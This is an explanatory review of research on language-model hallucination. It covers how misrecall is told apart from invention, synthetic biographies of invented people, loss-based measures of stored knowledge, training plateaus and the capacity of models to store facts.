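# Experiments with Invented People and Facts: Telling Misremembering from Invention in Language Models

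## Why is it hard to say whether a model misremembered or made something up?

Large language models are computer programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it. They sometimes produce fluent, specific statements about real people that are false, and researchers usually call such errors hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI and the paper's first author. They asked it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

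Two explanations fit these answers equally well. In one, DeepSeek's training text contained the birthday, perhaps in a short biography on a conference page, and the model failed to reproduce it. In the other, the training text contained nothing on the subject, and the model gave dates because the question asked for one. We can't tell which is right from the answers alone. Three different dates look like guesswork, but a model that had learned the right date too weakly to favor it over the alternatives would also give varying answers. A nearly correct answer doesn't settle the question either. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of his dissertation, GPT-4o gave a wrong title and the year 2002, one year off, while a Llama model gave 2007. GPT-4o's year could be a garbled memory or a sensible estimate from the dates of Kalai's other work.

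Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that counting right and wrong answers doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but can't retrieve it. The distinction matters for reducing errors because the remedies differ. Missing facts call for a larger model or broader training text, while stored facts that the model can't retrieve call for changes to the later stages of training or to how people phrase the question.

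### From training text to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and computing again. This process is called next-token prediction. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are its many adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm works through the training text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers.

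The finished model contains only the effect of the training text on its weights, not the text itself. It computes probabilities for the next token whether or not the weights hold any information about the person. A model with no information about Kalai still ranks the days of the year, so it can output a specific date.

An *attribute* is one property of a person, such as a birth date, a university or an employer. An *exposure* is one appearance of a fact in the training text. *Storage* means that the model's weights contain information about a fact, whether or not a question can bring it out. *Extraction* means that the model produces a stored fact in answer to a question worded differently from the training text.

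Whether a model answers correctly can depend on how the question is worded. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) gives the example of a model that correctly completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fails when asked which city he was born in. A model trained on internet text may also have seen the same question with its answer, in which case a correct reply shows only that it can repeat the exchange.

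A *misrecall* is a wrong answer about a stored fact. An *invention* is a specific wrong answer given when the weights hold nothing about the fact, because the training text never gave it or because the model did not retain it. *Abstention* means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". DeepSeek was explicitly invited to abstain but produced three dates.

### Four histories of a wrong answer

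Between the training text and the answer, a fact can fail at four points.

| What happened to the fact | What the experimenter must know to place an error here | Sorted by exposure | Sorted by storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | The whole training text, well enough to rule the fact out in any wording | Invention | Invention |
| Taught but not retained | That the training text contained the fact, and that no test finds a trace of it in the weights | Misremembering | Invention |
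| Stored but not extractable | That some test finds the fact in the weights, and that no reworded question brings it out | Misremembering | Misrecall |
| Extractable but answered wrongly | That at least one reworded question brings the fact out, though the question at hand did not | Misremembering | Misrecall |

The table assumes that the training text is accurate about the person. Text on the open web may be wrong, and a model can accurately reproduce an error it learned from that text.

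To show that a fact was never taught, researchers have to establish that it appears nowhere in the training text, not even in a single sentence of a forum post or in French. Showing that the model stored a fact is easier, at least when the test succeeds. Researchers can give the model the original passage up to the missing word and see whether it fills in the fact, or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). A failed test is much weaker evidence, since a better one might have succeeded. The labels "not retained" and "not extractable" are therefore provisional, and researchers may move errors out of those rows as tests improve.

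A model might also store only part of a fact, such as the month of someone's birth but not the day. For a single person, it is often impossible to tell a weak memory from luck, so experimenters prefer to average over many people, because a model that has stored nothing about any of their birthdays should, on average, give the right day a probability of roughly one in 365.

"Taught" and "stored" come apart because an exposure is only an occasion for learning. It nudges the weights, and the nudge may be too small to matter, or later training may undo it. This is where published schemes disagree, mostly without remarking on it. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, sort errors by exposure. Their Type A covers cases where the correct fact was in the pretraining data, Type B cases where a wrong fact was there or the model took a fact out of context, and Type C cases where the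 data held neither. They looked at cases in which models had named the wrong college for a US senator, searched for the right one in C4, a public collection of web text, and commonly found it there. They describe Type A errors as likely incorrect recollection. But finding a senator's college in C4 shows at most that the model had the chance to learn it. If the weights kept nothing, there was nothing to recollect, and the wrong college was as much an invention as it would have been for a senator nobody had ever written about. (Even the exposure is uncertain here: the makers of the Llama models did not disclose their training data, and Ravichander and colleagues used C4 as a potential source.)

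Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify errors differently, by repeating a question with different wordings, instructions and settings for picking tokens. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a "confabulation". Confabulation in this sense covers errors about facts the model was never taught, facts it didn't retain, and facts it stored but didn't produce under any of the variants tried. If a senator's college appeared in the training text but the model retained nothing about it, an error about the college would therefore count as bad recollection under *HALoGEN*'s scheme and as confabulation under Kim and colleagues'. Both schemes are correct about what they measure, but neither measures whether the model stored the fact.

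Models make errors even on extractable facts, where they demonstrably can produce the answer. These errors are common enough that the framework in *HACK* (2025) gives them their own label, and they appeared alongside errors from missing knowledge in its tests across multiple models and datasets.

### Checking answers against the world

Many classification schemes avoid the problem of training data by comparing the output only with the world. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorts hallucinations into 11 kinds. Its main division among factual errors is between a "fact contradiction", which established knowledge can directly refute, and a "fact fabrication", which is unverifiable and has no basis in real-world knowledge. This distinction goes back at least to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023).

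Whether an answer is called a contradiction or a fabrication depends on what the public record contains, not on whether the model misremembered or made something up. DeepSeek's "3 July" is a contradiction because it conflicts with Kalai's known birthday, and it would still be one if the training text had never mentioned him. If no public record gave his birthday, the same answer would count as a fabrication.

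One category in *HAD*, "factual recall error," is defined by a cause, the model's failure to recall or access relevant knowledge. Yet Xu and colleagues produced their examples by having GPT-4o alter correct answers to fit each type's definition. The sample error in their opening illustration lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, among three pretrained language models. A reader can see that the item is wrong, but not why a model would write it. The taxonomy still serves its purpose, which is to train detectors that find and correct false passages, but its categories can't be used to distinguish misrecall from invention.

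Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to world-based definitions for a related reason. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may still name the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. Its answer is out of date but agrees with its training data. They would call that a failure of factuality and keep "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or with text the user supplied. This definition is closer to the question of misremembering, but applying it again requires knowing what was in the training data. Bang and colleagues assume that Wikipedia was, which is reasonable for most large models but still a proxy. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adds that nobody has generally established that a model's pretraining data could answer every question in popular test sets.

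*HAD* is more useful for a separate distinction, between inventing an attribute and inventing an entity. Xu and colleagues call a made-up quotation from a real politician a "fictional attribution" and a politician who does not exist a "fabricated entity". The wrong birthday is an error about an attribute, since Kalai is real and the question named him. Invented entities turn up when a model has to supply the names itself. For example, when Ravichander and colleagues asked for scientific references supporting false claims, they got titles that were not in a large index of papers.

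Checking a model's output against the world can mislead. Ravichander and colleagues collected software packages that models had imported in their code but that the official Python index did not list. For one Llama model, 21 of the 29 names appeared in C4, a collection of web text. Some of the matches they examined were modules private to one project, and others were packages no longer in use. The model may therefore have remembered real names and used them in the wrong context, rather than inventing them.

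A case from *HalluLens* falls between misremembering and invention. A user asks about Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections. The model invented these details about a shop that the user had invented. Likewise, in experiments with invented people, the experimenter supplies the name, and the model can invent only details to go with it, such as a birth date or an employer.

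### Missing and misused knowledge in the research literature

Kim and colleagues also checked how often hallucination research separates cases where a model lacks a fact from cases where it has the fact but misapplies it. They collected the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Nineteen of the 24 chose this distinction as one of the most important for sorting hallucinations, more than chose any other.

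Papers on hallucination rarely test whether a model misremembered or made something up. Kim and colleagues report that 15% of the 91 papers define hallucination as factual error, take some account of uncertainty and conclude that the model needs new knowledge. Most of these (11% of the 91) never checked whether the error disappears under a different phrasing, instruction or setting. Without the filters on definition and uncertainty, their full table marks 48 papers as needing new knowledge, and only seven of those tested rephrasing. *HALoGEN* and *HalluLens* are among the 41 that did not. This count somewhat overstates the gap, because "not tested" includes papers to which the test did not apply, and many of the 48 deal with summaries or other texts based on a supplied document.

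Rephrasing matters a good deal. Kim and colleagues put trivia questions to two mid-sized models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations; the rest were expressions of uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Existing uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and about 4% of the confabulations.

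The test counts an error as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one paraphrase of the question correctly, and the typical question in this group got a right answer on fewer than one paraphrase in five. The paraphrases contained no hints, but some of those right answers could be luck when there are few plausible ones. The share of confabulations is only an upper limit on what the model cannot reach, because another paraphrase might have worked. Kim and colleagues accept that nobody can verify from outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge.

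### What invented people settle

Experimenters can know which facts a model has seen if they invent the facts and control all of its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 100,000 people who do not exist and trained models on them from scratch, so they knew which facts each model had seen, in what wording and how often. If experimenters leave some invented people out of the training text entirely, every specific wrong answer about these *held-out people* concerns a fact the model was never taught. Fictional names alone would not be enough without this control over the training text. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested existing models with made-up names that had been screened against word lists and, for places, a geographical database and web searches, but outsiders cannot inspect those models' training data, so there was no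 guarantee that every name was absent from it. Even when experimenters know that a model has seen a fact, they may not know whether the model stored it. When a model names the wrong university for an invented person whose biography it saw a hundred times, the fact may have left no trace, it may be stored in the weights but not retrievable by any question, or the model may give it correctly when the question is worded differently. Finding out which is true takes further tests on the model.

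## How is a world of invented people built and measured?

Researchers who train models on invented people often start from the design of bioS, a synthetic data set that Allen-Zhu and Li built for their 2023 experiments. A script first makes up 100,000 full names by combining one of 400 first names, one of 400 middle names and one of 1,000 surnames, redrawing any duplicates. It then gives each person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, choosing each independently at random with every value equally likely. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the location of the employer's headquarters.

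The script turns a profile into text using sentence templates with a gap for the value. Each attribute has between 46 and 52 templates. The script picks one per attribute, fills the gaps and joins the six sentences into a biography of about 73 tokens. The table shows two biographies of one invented person, Anya Briar Forger.

| Attribute | Possible values | First biography | Second biography |
|---|---|---|---|
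| Birth date | 67,200 | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | Anya Briar Forger came into this world on October 2, 1996. |
| Birth city | 200 | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | She originated from Princeton, NJ. |
| University | 300 | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | She pursued advanced coursework at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. |
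| Major | 100 | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | She dedicated her studies to Communications. |
| Employer | 263 | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | She developed her career at Meta Platforms. |
| Work city | Set by the employer | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | She gained work experience in Menlo Park, CA. |

The basic version, bioS single, has one biography per person, with the sentences always in this order and the full name only in the first. Other versions have two or five biographies per person with freshly drawn templates, shuffle the sentences, or replace every pronoun with the full name. These are all forms of *knowledge augmentation*, which means stating the same fact in several wordings, orders or documents during training. Allen-Zhu and Li tried 15 combinations, and the choice strongly affected whether a model could answer questions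 about the people.

A model given one biography per person still trains on that biography hundreds of times. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their bioS models for 80,000 steps, each on 96 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 3.9 billion tokens in all. The 100,000 single biographies contain only 7.3 million tokens, so the model went through each one about 540 times. With five biographies per person and the same training settings, each person still had roughly 540 exposures, but each biography had only about 108. The experimenters can therefore vary the wording without changing how often each fact appears in training.

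### bioR, the version written by a language model

Template sentences are monotonous, so Allen-Zhu and Li made a second data set, bioR, from the same profiles. They gave each profile to Llama, a language model from Meta, and asked for a 50-word biography, varying the wording of the request. If a draft left out any of the six attributes, they had Llama write another. These biographies are about as long as those in bioS, but the order of the facts varies and the prose is closer to that on the web.

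Llama also added details that weren't in the profiles. It made Anya a renowned social media strategist who loves traveling. It gave Hunter Bennett Kenny, whose profile has him working for Kohl's in Menomonee Falls, Wisconsin, a home in Brooklyn and a past internship with Senator Chuck Schumer. If a model trained on bioR places Kenny in Brooklyn, it has accurately recalled something that Llama invented. The experimenters can check this because they have the whole text, but they would have to look beyond the six attributes they assigned.

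Rewriting also complicates the scoring. Llama shortened Anya's university to "MIT", but the answer key has the full name, and Allen-Zhu and Li accept only exact matches. A model that learned "MIT" and answered with it would therefore get no credit.

### What the design rules out

With real people, a model can sometimes estimate a fact it has not stored. GPT-4o's answer of 2002 for Kalai's dissertation may have been such an estimate. In bioS, attributes are independent, so Anya's university and employer give no clue to her birthday. A model that reliably gives the birthdays of many such people must therefore have stored them. This independence also produces some odd biographies. Johnathan Charles Wade, for example, works for Allstate but has a birth date in 2098.

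The work city isn't chosen independently, because it depends on the person's employer. A model that has learned who employs Anya can answer "Menlo Park" without having stored a link between her and the city, so a correct answer isn't good evidence that it stored one. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) adapted bioS to study how knowledge develops during training, and its version chooses a person's location at random, like every other attribute.

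Every person in bioS has a unique full name, so each question has one right answer. On the real web, a birthday that is wrong for one person may be right for someone with the same name. About 250 people in bioS share each first name and about 100 share each surname, so a model has to use the full name to tell people apart. If it gives Anya the birthday of another Forger, the experimenters can find the match in their records.

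A model might also complete a sentence correctly only because it has memorized that exact sentence. To guard against this, Zucchet and colleagues use 20 of the 25 templates for each attribute in training and keep 5 for testing, with a different split for each person. A template withheld for Anya still appears in training with other people's names, so if the model fails on it, the cause isn't unfamiliar wording. In every template, the name and the kind of attribute come before the value. The experimenters can therefore give the model an unfinished sentence such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in" and score it at any point in training, without first teaching it to answer questions.

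Allen-Zhu and Li used actual questions, six per person, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" They fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. This is a harder test than a new template, because a question looks quite different from a biography. The training text included the biographies of everyone in the test half and left out only the questions about them, so a wrong answer concerns a fact the model was taught. These people are easy to confuse with *held-out people*, whose biographies the model never saw.

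Zucchet and colleagues also scored their models on held-out people, who never appeared in training and so can be compared with those who did. Each invented person's name combines ordinary first, middle and last names, so a model may have seen every part of a held-out person's name but never the full name.

For people the model does see, experimenters can control how often each one appears. By default, Zucchet and colleagues gave everyone the same chance of appearing. In other runs, they made the chance of picking person *i* proportional to 1/*i*^α. With α at 0, everyone is equally common, and with α at 1, the first person appears a hundred times as often as the hundredth. This imitates the web, where a few people are mentioned on many pages and most on hardly any, but lets the experimenters choose who appears most often.

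### Attribute loss and the no-knowledge baseline

Counting right answers misses partial knowledge, so Zucchet and colleagues rely mainly on *attribute loss*. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true value:

Attribute loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(v₁) + ln p(v₂) + … + ln p(v_N)]

Here N is the number of attribute values tested, and p(v) is the probability the model gives to a true value after reading the text before it. A model that is certain of every true value has a loss of zero. When a value consists of several tokens, p(v) is the product of their probabilities, each computed given the text and tokens before it. Zucchet and colleagues sum the loss over these tokens without dividing by their number, so a long university name and a one-word major each count as one fact.

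The loss can be compared with the *no-knowledge baseline*, which is the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about any individual. A birth date in bioS combines one of 200 years, 12 months and 28 days (the script leaves out the 29th to the 31st), so there are 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible dates. Without information about Anya, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of 1/67,200. Its loss is then log₂ 67,200, or about 16.0 bits. This is about 11.1 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

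Suppose the model has stored only that Anya's birthday is in October. That leaves 5,600 dates, and the loss falls to about 8.6 nats. If it has also stored the year, 28 dates remain and the loss is 3.3 nats. The model would still name the wrong day 27 times out of 28, so the loss captures partial knowledge that a count of right answers would mostly miss.

The other independent attributes work in the same way:

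| Attribute in bioS | Baseline in bits | Baseline in nats | Accuracy of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 16.0 | 11.1 | 0.0015% |
| Birth city | 7.6 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| University | 8.2 | 5.7 | 0.33% |
| Major | 6.6 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Employer | 8.0 | 5.6 | 0.38% |

A complete profile contains about 46.6 bits. The work city adds nothing to this total because the employer determines it. When some values are more common than others, the baseline is the entropy of the distribution, −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of people with each value. Zucchet and colleagues average the baseline over their six attributes, which gives about 6.8 nats for the lists they used.

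They say that any model with a loss below the baseline must know something about specific individuals, which is nearly right. With 100,000 people and 67,200 dates, chance leaves some dates without anyone and gives others to four or five people. A model that had learned how often each date occurs, but not whose it is, could therefore lower its loss on birth dates from 11.1 to about 10.7 nats. The effect is negligible for majors or cities, because each value belongs to hundreds of people. Shuffling the dates among the names and testing the model again would help rule this out. If the model knows individuals' birth dates, its loss should be much higher on the shuffled pairs.

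The reverse inference, from a loss at the baseline to a model that has stored nothing, is even less reliable. Imagine a model that is certain of the right major for half of the people but so confident in wrong majors for the other half that it gives the true one a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Its loss is zero on the first half and 9.2 nats on the second, so the average is 4.6, exactly the baseline. It is therefore worth looking at how the loss is spread over individuals as well as at its average. The model cannot have stored anything about held-out people, so its ideal loss on them is the baseline, and a higher loss means that it is putting too much probability on specific wrong values.

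### Correcting accuracy for lucky guesses

Accuracy is still the more intuitive measure, and it is what matters to someone who asks a question. Zucchet and colleagues count a value as correct only if the model gets all of its tokens right. A model that has stored nothing will rarely guess a birth date, but it will guess the right major about 1% of the time because there are only 100 majors.

Suppose a model has stored the majors of a share *s* of the people and picks at random for everyone else. Its accuracy *A* will be *s* + (1 − *s*)/100, which rearranges to:

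*s* = (*A* − 0.01) / 0.99

An accuracy of 30% then means that the model has stored about 29.3% of the majors, so the correction is small. The correction matters far more when accuracy is low: at 2%, the model has stored only about 1% of the majors, and half of its right answers are lucky guesses.

The correction is also larger when one value is very common. In bioS, 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, so a model can score 13.7% on work cities by always answering "New York". Replacing 0.01 with 0.137 and 0.99 with 0.863 in the formula turns an accuracy of 30% into a stored share of 19%. Scoring only the first token of an answer raises the baseline further. Allen-Zhu and Li report a baseline of 37% for the first token of the university, because many university names start the same way.

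The formula treats each fact as either fully stored or absent. If a model had narrowed everyone's major down to ten candidates, it would be right 10% of the time, and the formula would give 9% as the share of majors stored, even though the model had stored something about everybody. The attribute loss would reflect this partial knowledge, because it would have fallen from 4.6 to 2.3 nats.

### Three ways to teach the invented facts

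Training a model from scratch, with random starting weights, gives the most control over its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li did this, as did Zucchet and colleagues. Small models are enough for this purpose. Most of the bioS experiments used models with 124 million weights, and Zucchet and colleagues' default model had 44 million, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Small models take little compute to train, so experimenters can train a new one for each condition. However, these models are less like the ones people use. A model trained only on short biographies has no other knowledge for the new facts to compete with, and no other language to learn.

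The second way is to continue training an existing model on invented people. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) did this with four models to study contradictory facts. They used SynWikiBio, a set of 3,000 biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom have a second biography with a different university or employer. Such a model can already handle ordinary English and has learned many real facts. The experimenters also know exactly how many times it was trained on each biography during the added training (40 times for GPT-2 XL, for example). But they no longer control the earlier training data, and the timing is unusual because all the new facts come in a single run after the model has learned everything else, whereas a real person's birthday may appear at any stage of pretraining.

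Adding invented facts to the text of an ordinary pretraining run avoids that problem, because the model learns them in the same period and in the same way as real ones. Zucchet and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which Chang and colleagues slightly altered the training text of a large language model. Researchers can choose how many times an invented fact appears and when, but they don't control the rest of the text, which may include the same names. The invented facts also have to share the model's limited capacity with billions of unrelated words. Large training runs are expensive, which makes it hard to repeat the experiment with different wordings or exposure counts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did 15 times with small models.

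### When the model may already have met the name

With the last two methods, an "invented" person or thing may already have been in the model's training text, a problem called *contamination*. Random assignment offers some protection for people the model is later taught about. If the model has read about a real Niels Cavalli, this won't help it guess the university that a script picks for an invented Niels Cavalli, though it may make the new fact harder to learn. Contamination is worse for held-out people, because a specific answer that looks like an invention could be an accurate memory of the real namesake.

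For SynWikiBio, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o generate people's names and discarded any that appeared in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that they describe as the training corpus of GPT-2. They made the names of birthplaces, universities and companies from random letters and filtered these too. Cavalli, for example, grew up in Actm, Etpofnm, studied at the University of Ukopnwm and works for Ivlpfv International. Models are unlikely to have associations with these names, but the names also look unlike anything in ordinary text. The lists are also short. With 25 universities, a random guess is right 4% of the time, and the no-knowledge baseline is only 3.2 nats.

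The filter's reliability depends on how closely the corpus matches the model's training data. Outside researchers built OpenWebText to reconstruct the unreleased collection that OpenAI used for GPT-2, so even for GPT-2 XL it is only a close substitute for the real training text. Pham and colleagues list the training data as unavailable for the three other models in the study, which include Qwen3-4B from 2025. A name missing from OpenWebText may well occur in those models' training data.

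*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses a program that learns which letters tend to follow one another in real names and then generates new names, such as Norminsk for a city. These names are also not guaranteed to be new to the models. They are more natural than random letters, but they carry hints. A model that has never seen the name Norminsk could still guess from its ending that the city is in Russia.

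Publishing research on invented people can also leak facts about them into training data. Anya Briar Forger's profile appears in a public paper, so a model trained on recent web text may have learned her birthday. Experimenters can check for leaks by measuring an existing model's attribute loss on their invented people before training it on them. If the loss is already below the baseline, some of the facts have probably leaked.

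## How much exposure and capacity does a fact need before it is stored?

Zucchet and colleagues tracked the attribute loss of their 44-million-weight model throughout training and found that it went through three phases. The model trained on biographies of about 64,000 invented people for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step, so each person appeared about 32 times, in new wording each time.

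In the first phase, which was very short, the model learned how common each value is, which brought the loss down to the no-knowledge baseline. In the second phase, the loss stayed there for a long stretch, and accuracy on individuals remained close to zero even though the model kept training on their biographies. In the third phase, the loss fell below the baseline and the model began to give the right values for particular people. At the same time, it began to give confident wrong values for held-out people.

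When Zucchet and colleagues varied the population from 4,000 to 256,000, the length of the plateau grew almost linearly with the number of people. Doubling the population halves how often each person comes up, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of exposures per person at every population size. They take this as support for a statistical explanation, in which a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the values go with the name. The plateau may instead occur because the weights are stuck at a point where small changes hardly affect the loss. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million weights, and in a network that replaced attention with another mechanism. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar plateau in Pythia,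 a family of open models.

### What forms during the plateau

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. It computes what share of each token's input to draw from each earlier token, and these shares are called the attention pattern. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately.

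Earlier studies of factual recall suggest that information usually moves through these layers in three steps. In the unfinished sentence "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", attention in the first layer gathers the parts of the name at "Zhu". Feed-forward parts of later layers then work like a lookup table, adding what the weights contain about that name. Finally, attention in the last layer brings the item that fits "degree" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the major.

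Learning uses the same connections in reverse. When the model predicts the wrong major, the training algorithm traces the error back to the tokens on which the prediction drew. If the prediction drew mostly on "holds a degree in", little of the correction reaches the name, and the lookup table hardly changes. Zucchet and colleagues therefore suspected that the plateau lasts as long as the model takes to build the route from name to stored fact. They tested this with a method they call attention patching:

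1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and save copies of it, called checkpoints, at several points between step 0 and step 16,000.
2. Start a second model from the same random weights with which the reference began.
3. Run each training text through both the second model and one chosen checkpoint. At every layer, replace the second model's attention pattern with the checkpoint's.
4. Train the rest of the second model as usual and leave the checkpoint unchanged.

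The second model gets the checkpoint's attention patterns but none of its feed-forward weights, so it still has to learn the facts. When the patterns came from a checkpoint saved after the plateau, it learned without a plateau. Patterns from within the plateau helped more the later the checkpoint was saved. Those from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than an untrained model's patterns. At those steps, the reference model attended mostly to the words that indicate the attribute, which are enough to learn the common values, and little to the name.

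The experiment changes only the attention patterns, so it is good evidence that they hold learning back. The evidence for the particular route is weaker. Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention paid to the name when predicting a value rose throughout the plateau, whereas the model learned within a few hundred steps to gather the parts of the name. They acknowledge that these measurements are correlational and do not show what information the attention carries. The Pythia results fit their account, since during the plateau those models had already learned the template wording but had only begun to learn about the names. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also describes learning attention patterns as pivotal to the plateaus of small transformers on tasks other than factual recall, such as computing moving sums.

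Zucchet and colleagues conclude that a model forgets the data it sees during the plateau. If they are right, early exposures count for little. The model would retain nothing about a person whose biographies all appeared during that period, even though there might have been many of them.

### Uneven exposure and warm-up

A model that has built the route for some people should be able to use it for others, so it might leave the plateau sooner if a few people appear very often. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by varying the power-law exponent α, which sets how unequal the exposures are. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. At 0.7, the most frequent person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. Higher values lengthened the plateau, probably because the model memorized the few people it saw most.

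Unequal exposure shortens the plateau, but the model then learns less about the rarest people in the third phase, when each person's facts need exposures of their own. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" each appeared eight times as often as any other person. Over 16,000 steps, the model saw about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each other person. It was confident and correct about the celebrities but gave the right value only about half the time for the rest. The best amount of inequality for the final result therefore depends on how much of the training the plateau would otherwise take up. Zucchet and colleagues found that the best α rose with the number of people and fell with longer training.

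They got better results by changing the distribution partway through training. In their warm-up schedule, the model trains on a subset of people until it has had time to form the route, then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, each appearing only 16 times on average, this gave an accuracy of 94.9%. To check whether the gain came simply from concentrating on fewer people, they trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It reached 97.7% on those, or 63.3% over all 128,000, so the warm-up model stored about 50% more facts. This suggests that the order in which people appear in training can matter as much as how often they appear. These are single runs, and the warm-up settings were the best from a search, but the difference is large.

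### How many facts fit in a model

None of these models was short of room. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much room a model has in a 2024 follow-up to their biography experiments. They counted knowledge in bits, as the amount by which a model reduces the uncertainty about the invented people:

Bits stored = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (47.6 − value loss)]

N is the number of people, and N₀ is the number of full names the script could have produced, 160 million. Both losses are in bits per person. The 47.6 bits are the 46.6 bits of the independent attributes plus one for the pronoun, which the script also picks at random. A model at the no-knowledge baseline gets no credit for the attributes, and a model with partial knowledge gets partial credit. The names count because a model that can generate exactly the people in the data set has learned which of the possible names are in it. For 100,000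 people, this adds 10.6 bits per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li divided the total information stored, in bits, by the model's number of weights, or parameters. With 1,000 exposures per person, models from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly everything. With 100 exposures per person, they stored at most about 1 bit per parameter.

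Capacity per parameter gives an estimate of how many people a small model can hold. The 124-million-parameter model from the 2023 experiments has 88 million parameters if one leaves out vocabulary that never occurs in the biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store 176 million bits. With several million people, a name and profile take about 53 bits, so the model has room for roughly 3.3 million people after 1,000 exposures each. At 1 bit per parameter, the figure is about 1.6 million. The 100,000 people in the 2023 experiments needed only about 3% of the higher capacity, and the 64,000 people in Zucchet and colleagues' default run needed about 5% of their smaller model's capacity by the same measure, so errors in those experiments must have causes other than a lack of capacity.

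Later estimates are of the same order of magnitude as the 2-bit figure. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, and training at higher numerical precision raised this only from 3.51 to 3.83. These estimates come from synthetic sequences rather than facts about named people, so they don't necessarily mean the earlier models could have stored more profiles. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range.

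Capacity depends on architecture as well as the number of parameters, mainly when facts have had fewer exposures. After 1,000 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li found little difference between architectures. Removing all the feed-forward layers left capacity unchanged, so attention layers can evidently store facts too. After 100 exposures, removing them cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, and GPT-2-style models stored about 1.3 times as much as Llama-style ones. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar pattern in ordinary training text, where models trained on the same data did about equally well on frequent facts but differed on rare ones.

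A model that has seen each fact only a few times may have stored far less than it can hold. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to return the right web address for a search query. After two exposures to each query-address pair, a 0.6-billion-parameter model had stored only 0.19 bits per parameter. After 16 exposures, it ranked the right address first for 67.4% of the pairs, slightly more than the 64.3% that a model 23 times larger (14 billion parameters) reached after two.

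Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when there are more facts than a model can hold, its accuracy falls below what its capacity allows, especially when some facts are much more frequent than others. They propose using the training loss to choose which facts to leave out.

### Competition from other text

To imitate the mix of text in real training data, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven-eighths of the tokens from junk biographies of 100 million people, each appearing less than once on average. The model could learn almost nothing about these people, yet its capacity for the remaining, useful biographies fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, compared with 100 exposures and no junk. The reduction was a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000, measured against the same baseline. Junk that instead repeated the biographies of 1,000 people did no harm. Adding a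 special marker to the start of each useful biography also helped, reducing the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

When facts are mixed into web text, longer training may not help a model learn them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained 70-million-parameter models on mixtures with different shares of biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero when the share was 25% or less, and rose steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero even after they extended training to 512 billion tokens, enough for each biography to appear about 3,000 times. Yet if these biographies contain about as much information as those in bioS, all 320,000 would fit into a small part of the model's capacity.

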